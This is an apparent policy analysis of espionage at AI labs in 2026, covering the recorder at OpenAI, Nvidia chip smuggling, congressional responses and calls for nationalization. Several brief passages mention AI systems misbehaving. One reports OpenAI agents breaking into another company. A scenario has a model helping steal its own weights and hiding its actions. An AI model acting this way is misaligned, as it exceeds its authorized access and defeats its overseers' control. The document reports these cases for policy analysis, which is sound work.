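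By the end of July 2026, concern about unsafe or misused models had led to two recent attempts to control labs by law, the June order and the Kill Switch Act. Fear of theft had led to the January 2025 rule on sending weights abroad, which the Trump administration dropped. Its newer measures on copying, such as the science adviser's April memorandum on distillation and the partnerships in NSPM-11, were voluntary for the labs. Aschenbrenner and Arnold wanted much stricter control because of theft, but the government had not adopted their plans.

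The cases are few, and the comparison is not quite fair because OpenAI had admitted that its agents broke into another company, while nobody had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen a frontier model's weights. There is still good reason to expect the difference to last. If a model attacks someone, its developer is the source of the danger, so the obvious response is to control the developer, whereas officials can treat a lab robbed by a spy as the victim, as they treated Micron.

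A model could also take part in its own theft, as Agent-4 does in the AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario. If American officials found out, the Kill Switch Act would probably apply, because it covers models that hide their actions or gain unauthorized access to their own weights. The secretary could then order OpenBrain to shut down Agent-4, but the copy in China would keep running.

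## Autumn 2026: spy cases at AI companies and the response in Washington

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, who represents Silicon Valley in Congress and is the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI). He asked about every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to obtain their model weights, and what they were doing to prevent such theft. Khanna warned that a single theft by China could wipe out the American lead. He thought a hostile group with no state behind it might endanger all of humanity with a stolen model, according to the Reuters journalist Alper, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

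Alper noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had reported many cases of distillation, but that few thefts of weights were known. The companies did not immediately comment, and none of their answers to Khanna seems to have become public by early December. By then, no company or government had publicly confirmed that a foreign state had stolen a frontier model's weights. Khanna's party, the Democrats, was in the minority and could not force the companies to answer. That may change in January 2027, when the party takes control of Congress.

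In 2026 unauthorized users reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model through a supplier's systems. A House letter published by the Office of Rep. Latta noted that this was "not model-weight theft", because the intruders had used the model without copying it.

### A hidden recorder at OpenAI

On the date of Khanna's letters, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder behind a television in a San Francisco conference room where executives discussed research, product plans and business deals. OpenAI says it used its own models to examine the device and identify the employee who had planted it, then went to the FBI. On 9 October agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who had lived in California since 2015 and worked at OpenAI as an engineer since July 2025. OpenAI dismissed him.

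Alfozan is charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept spoken conversations, according to the Justice Department's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). The maximum sentence is five years in prison. The National reported in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026) that he has pleaded not guilty.

The criminal complaint alleges that Alfozan used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms and the places where executives met outside partners. Someone using a chatbot account linked to his wife had asked how to build and hide a recorder. On 5 October, five days after OpenAI found the device, a camera showed him entering the room and looking behind the television. The same day, security staff opened a bag he had left unattended and found a similar recorder beside his wallet, according to CBS News'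 *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

OpenAI had "no indications" that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). Prosecutors later said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of his devices, dozens of them allegedly of meetings at OpenAI. The recorder behind the television had been there for only about two days, so if the allegation is right, he had probably recorded other meetings without anyone noticing.

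Recordings of research meetings could contain algorithmic secrets, but the material prosecutors have publicly described has more to do with OpenAI's business. Court filings say Alfozan recorded a meeting with representatives of a foreign government and photographed a confidential term sheet with another company, according to ASPI (2026), an Australian think tank that publishes a weekly digest of press reports.

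Prosecutors have also described many links between Alfozan and Saudi Arabia. He allegedly searched for documents about executives' visits to the country and for the names of colleagues likely to meet Saudi ministers. He was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture there, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Prosecutors say a member of the Saudi military booked and paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son several days after his arrest.

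Senior officials presented the case as a national security matter from the start. Attorney General Todd Blanche called the theft of such technology a serious threat, and Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, made a similar point. Prosecutors were more cautious in court. In mid-November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, they said they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A week later, a prosecutor told the court that investigators had found trade-secret material on Alfozan's computer. Both statements can be true, because an engineer may have such material for his work.

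On 24 November Judge Alex Tse released Alfozan on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," he said. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, arguing that Alfozan's extensive contacts with Saudi officials gave him a reason to flee. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* reported that a judge would hear the request on 3 December. The trial is due to begin on 20 January 2027, though the defence wants a delay.

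To convict Alfozan on the narrow charge of illegal recording, prosecutors do not have to prove that he was working for Saudi Arabia or explain why he wanted the recordings. That helps the government, which failed to keep its espionage verdict against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding because it could not prove whom he meant to help. But a conviction for illegal recording would not establish that a state was behind the recordings.

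### Years of security warnings

Some former OpenAI employees were not surprised by the recorder. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that staff had been warning OpenAI's leaders and board about weak security since before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came to believe that managers cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 Leopold Aschenbrenner titled his memo on the subject "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

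Their main complaint was that too many people had access to too much information. OpenAI kept most of its code in one large repository, and anyone with access could read the details of projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity once gave it some protection, but AI agents can now search that much code quickly. Research documents were spread across GitHub and the messaging service Slack, which many employees could read. Three people also said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where researchers test new models.

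OpenAI replied that it is one of the world's most targeted organizations and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and says the large repository contains neither the weights nor critical details of its models. It has restricted access to sensitive research and now reviews its internal tools regularly. A spokeswoman said the company's recent actions showed its security programme "doing its job".

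This reply is more reassuring about weights than about algorithmic secrets. OpenAI could guard its weights well while hundreds of employees could still read about the methods behind them, and the staff's complaints were mostly about code and documents. Managers also seem to have accepted that the problem was serious. One of Reuters' sources said that in August the executive Thibault Sottiaux moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security infrastructure.

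Two security firms say they gained access to AI companies' internal systems. In July researchers from Hacktron AI entered some of OpenAI's systems, including the large repository. OpenAI thanked them for sharing their findings and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks. In late October another firm, Cathedral Systems, said it had reached Slack channels where Anthropic's employees discussed sensitive details of models. Anthropic confirmed that someone had accessed data, but named only business contacts and basic account records. The OpenAI case is the stronger evidence because the company did not dispute the researchers' account. It suggests that a capable intelligence service, which would not have reported the weakness, could have done the same.

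The labs have begun to protect themselves without waiting for a federal rule. ASPI's digest cites a *Financial Times* report that the labs are hiring former CIA staff and restricting employees' movements to counter state-sponsored spying. DePue, a former OpenAI researcher who resigned in April, agrees with Aschenbrenner that competition keeps the labs from putting security ahead of speed. But in 2026, fixing OpenAI's weaknesses still depended mainly on its own managers.

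### Nvidia and the smuggled chips

The case that drew the most attention in Washington that autumn concerned chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had a relationship with Alice Huang (no relation), an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought Nvidia's chips. According to Mint, *The New York Times* reported that US intelligence agencies considered her a Chinese intelligence asset. IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026) reported that China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated" and that Jensen Huang told House leaders he did not believe she was a spy.

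The allegation may also be narrower than the headlines suggested. US officials told congressional staff that there was no evidence that China's Ministry of State Security had directed Alice Huang to spy on Jensen Huang, according to ASPI's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. An intelligence service can still value a relationship it did not arrange. Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

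The evidence that chips reached China is better. On 3 December Huang acknowledged to the committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into the country, but he said he had not believed that Megaspeed was involved. US authorities are investigating Megaspeed. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list in June 2025. Five months later Huang said publicly that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. He testified that he could not remember when he had learned of the ban on sales to Megaspeed.

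Chip smuggling affects how much China could gain from stolen weights, because export controls are meant to limit its supply of the chips needed to run them. The smuggling is not itself theft of AI secrets, since Nvidia received payment for the chips.

Huang resigned on 12 November and returned on 23 November, according to *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup* (Day, 2026), an opinion piece that takes his side. *Alabama Senator Britt takes part in pointed questioning of Jensen Huang* (Alabama Public Radio, 2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him at Trump's insistence. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that during Huang's absence Trump called him twice and Vice President Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. ASPI's digest cites a *Washington Post* report that Pete Hegseth and other Pentagon officials discussed using the Defense Production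 Act as leverage over the board. The fictional president in *AI 2027* uses the same law to shut down OpenBrain's rivals.

The White House therefore pressed a major AI company, in the middle of a spy scandal, to restore the executive whom the scandal had damaged. This was a greater intrusion into a company's management than anything the government is known to have done in response to the OpenAI recorder. But officials who wanted tighter security would have had more reason to keep the executive out, at least until investigators had finished. The Justice Department had not formally investigated him before he returned, according to a Reuters report in ASPI's digest.

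### How Washington responded

Congress treated Nvidia much as it had treated the satellite makers in 1998, as a possible source of the leak. On 1 December leaders of two House committees questioned Jensen Huang in private for more than 11 hours. Teter appeared the next day, and lawmakers said he contradicted Huang. He testified that Alice Huang had asked for a job handling Nvidia's government relations in China, which Jensen Huang had not mentioned. KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reported that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, thought Nvidia probably had the controls of a video-game chip company.

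The Senate hearing on 3 December was equally hostile, and several Republicans broke with Trump to criticize Huang. The committee authorized a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. Senators also discussed summoning Nvidia's directors. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and that its board had set up a committee to oversee national security and export controls.

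In November the Commerce Department penalized the suspected smugglers by adding Megaspeed, five affiliates and Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, to the Entity List, according to a Bloomberg report that ASPI relayed. The listing is a first-degree response. Nvidia has also reportedly told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia.

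On 5 November the Justice Department announced a Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI. The task force coordinates criminal and civil cases across the department, recommends priorities, and advises on new laws that would promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. Its targets include foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters who misuse AI. Prosecutors must notify it of AI cases on request.

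Blanche signed the memorandum creating the task force on 13 October, the day the charge against Alfozan became public. The shared date probably means little, since ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* traces the reorganization to an executive order Trump signed on 29 September, the day before OpenAI found the recorder. The new task force also absorbed one the department had announced in January.

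It is unclear whether the task force will do much about theft. The Disruptive Technology Strike Force, now reportedly disbanded, let prosecutors work directly with the Commerce officials who enforce export controls. For the new task force, MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* lists only members from the Justice Department, including the FBI and the National Security Division. They can prosecute a spy at a lab, but the task force has no power to set the lab's security standards.

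*The New York Times* found that foreign spies were targeting AI companies more often and more aggressively, and judged that the administration had shown little interest in the problem, IANS reported on 2 December. The newspaper drew on court records and more than 20 interviews. It found that the spies came from Russia and the Persian Gulf states as well as China, and that corporate competitors were stealing too. If this is right, a policy that concentrates on China will miss part of the threat. But some of those interviewed were former law enforcement officials, who may be inclined to favour more spending on law enforcement.

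In a report on Chinese AI models dated 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recommended sharing information about threats, strengthening defences and penalising "illicit extraction" from American models. Like the earlier measures against distillation, these proposals mostly belong to the first and second degrees of state control. The committee also worried that Americans might install Chinese models, and its closest comparison was with the cheap Huawei and ZTE equipment that American telephone networks had bought despite warnings.

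The Congress that meets in January may be more willing to impose rules on the labs. An Associated Press report carried by WPXI lists the leading proposals: federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models, compulsory incident reporting, transparency rules and a "kill switch". Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that Huang's conduct showed why Congress must pass laws on the industry. Lawmakers have not agreed on which proposals to adopt or whether federal law should override state laws, and Trump resists anything that might slow the industry. Republican Senator Rand Paul blocked a kill-switch bill in September.

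Most of these proposals address dangerous behaviour by models. Compulsory reporting could help against theft, but only if lawmakers count attempts to steal weights or secrets as incidents. Khanna would then have a legal right to much of the information he requested in September.

### Who wants nationalization, and why

*We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, by the journalist Ackerman (2026), made the most direct demand for a takeover. It appeared on 30 October, 17 days after the charge against Alfozan became public. Ackerman opens by arguing that AI is dangerous and that the few rich men who control it can't be trusted, which would be reasons to nationalize the labs even without any spying. He compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and cites researchers who fear that it could kill everyone. He also attacks a draft bill, supported by Anthropic, under which regulators would step in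 only if a model might kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

Truthdig's *The CEO and the Spy* connects espionage more closely with private control, arguing that the Nvidia affair shows the danger of leaving powerful technologies to private companies, which puts intelligence and military matters beyond public oversight. But much of the essay is about market power, surveillance and unreliable products, and it dismisses today's AI as fundamentally mindless. The affair is also an awkward example for advocates of state control. The essay complains that the administration let Huang join talks with China despite knowing of the intelligence agencies' suspicions. A government that overlooked such a warning about a private executive might not protect a nationalized lab any better.

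People who cite spying tend to ask for less than a takeover. Amy Kremer, chair of the campaign group Humans First, wants closer scrutiny of foreign nationals at AI companies. She points out that a spy can learn a great deal from a lab's plans and partners without stealing a model, which fits the allegations against Alfozan. But he was a lawful permanent resident, and a rule written like the Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic, which exempted permanent residents, would not have stopped him.

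Trump has considered government ownership for financial reasons. When *TIME* asked whether the government would take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. His model was the government's 2025 purchase of about 9.9 per cent of the chipmaker Intel. OpenAI had reportedly discussed a 5 per cent stake, linked to a plan for Americans to share in the gains from AI. That stake would be worth $70 billion at the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in the autumn.

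In July, Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) described stakes of this kind as nationalization. But a small holding would not amount to a government takeover if OpenAI's managers still directed the company's work. The government has no seat on Intel's board, though it may have other ways to apply pressure. A Commerce Department lawyer told Intel in 2025 that refusing the government's terms "will have consequences", according to company notes reported by *Wired* and cited in ASPI's digest.

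The labs' own leaders have asked for stronger government powers, again because of what their models might do. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that the government should be able to block training runs and releases, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how intelligent AI systems may become. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article, quotes their warnings about losing control. Trump's adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that large labs could afford to comply with the new rules but start-ups could not. Senator Bernie Sanders, also concerned about what the models might do, wants a permanent ban on superintelligence and calls AI development a national emergency.

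In June, Thierer of the R Street Institute listed safety, security, jobs and the sharing of wealth as the usual justifications for government control of a technology. By December, people had applied all four to AI. Security against foreign spies was perhaps the least prominent, despite that autumn's spy stories.

### How the cases fit the five conditions

None of the autumn's cases met all five conditions for a theft to cause a takeover.

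| Case | Did a theft succeed? | Did someone notice? | Did investigators attribute it to a state? | Did officials treat it as an emergency? | Did the state take over the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorder at OpenAI | Recordings, allegedly; no sign of stolen weights | Yes, though perhaps not the earlier recordings | No | No; prosecutors brought an ordinary criminal case | No |
| Researchers inside OpenAI's systems | They gained access, but no theft of weights is known | Yes; the researchers told OpenAI | No state was involved | No | No |
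| Nvidia's chips | Smuggling, with no proven theft of secrets | Yes | Officials disagree with China about Alice Huang | Congress investigated urgently; the White House defended the chief executive | No |

The recorder case comes closest to the kind of theft the forecast requires, but it falls short mainly because a foreign state's involvement is unproven. Prosecutors can show that Alfozan had Saudi contacts, but they have not shown that anyone in Riyadh asked for or received the recordings. Even if they had, Washington's response might have been mild, because Saudi Arabia is an American partner and a customer for American AI. The forecasters had China in mind. A theft by a friendly state would test whether officials care more about the loss or about who gained from it.

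The government stayed at the first and second degrees in its response to the labs. It prosecuted an employee, and the security partnerships it had offered in June under NSPM-11 remained voluntary. Nvidia faced more hostility than OpenAI, although its failings concerned hardware. Lawmakers believed Nvidia had profited from the sales and ignored warnings about a customer, whereas OpenAI had itself found the recorder and reported it to the FBI.

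OpenAI might receive less sympathy if someone stole its weights. The staff's warnings are now public, so officials could ask why managers did not act on them sooner.

The autumn's cases could still affect the law. If Congress moved as fast as it did after earlier spy scandals, a law prompted by the recorder or the Nvidia affair would come between April and August 2027.
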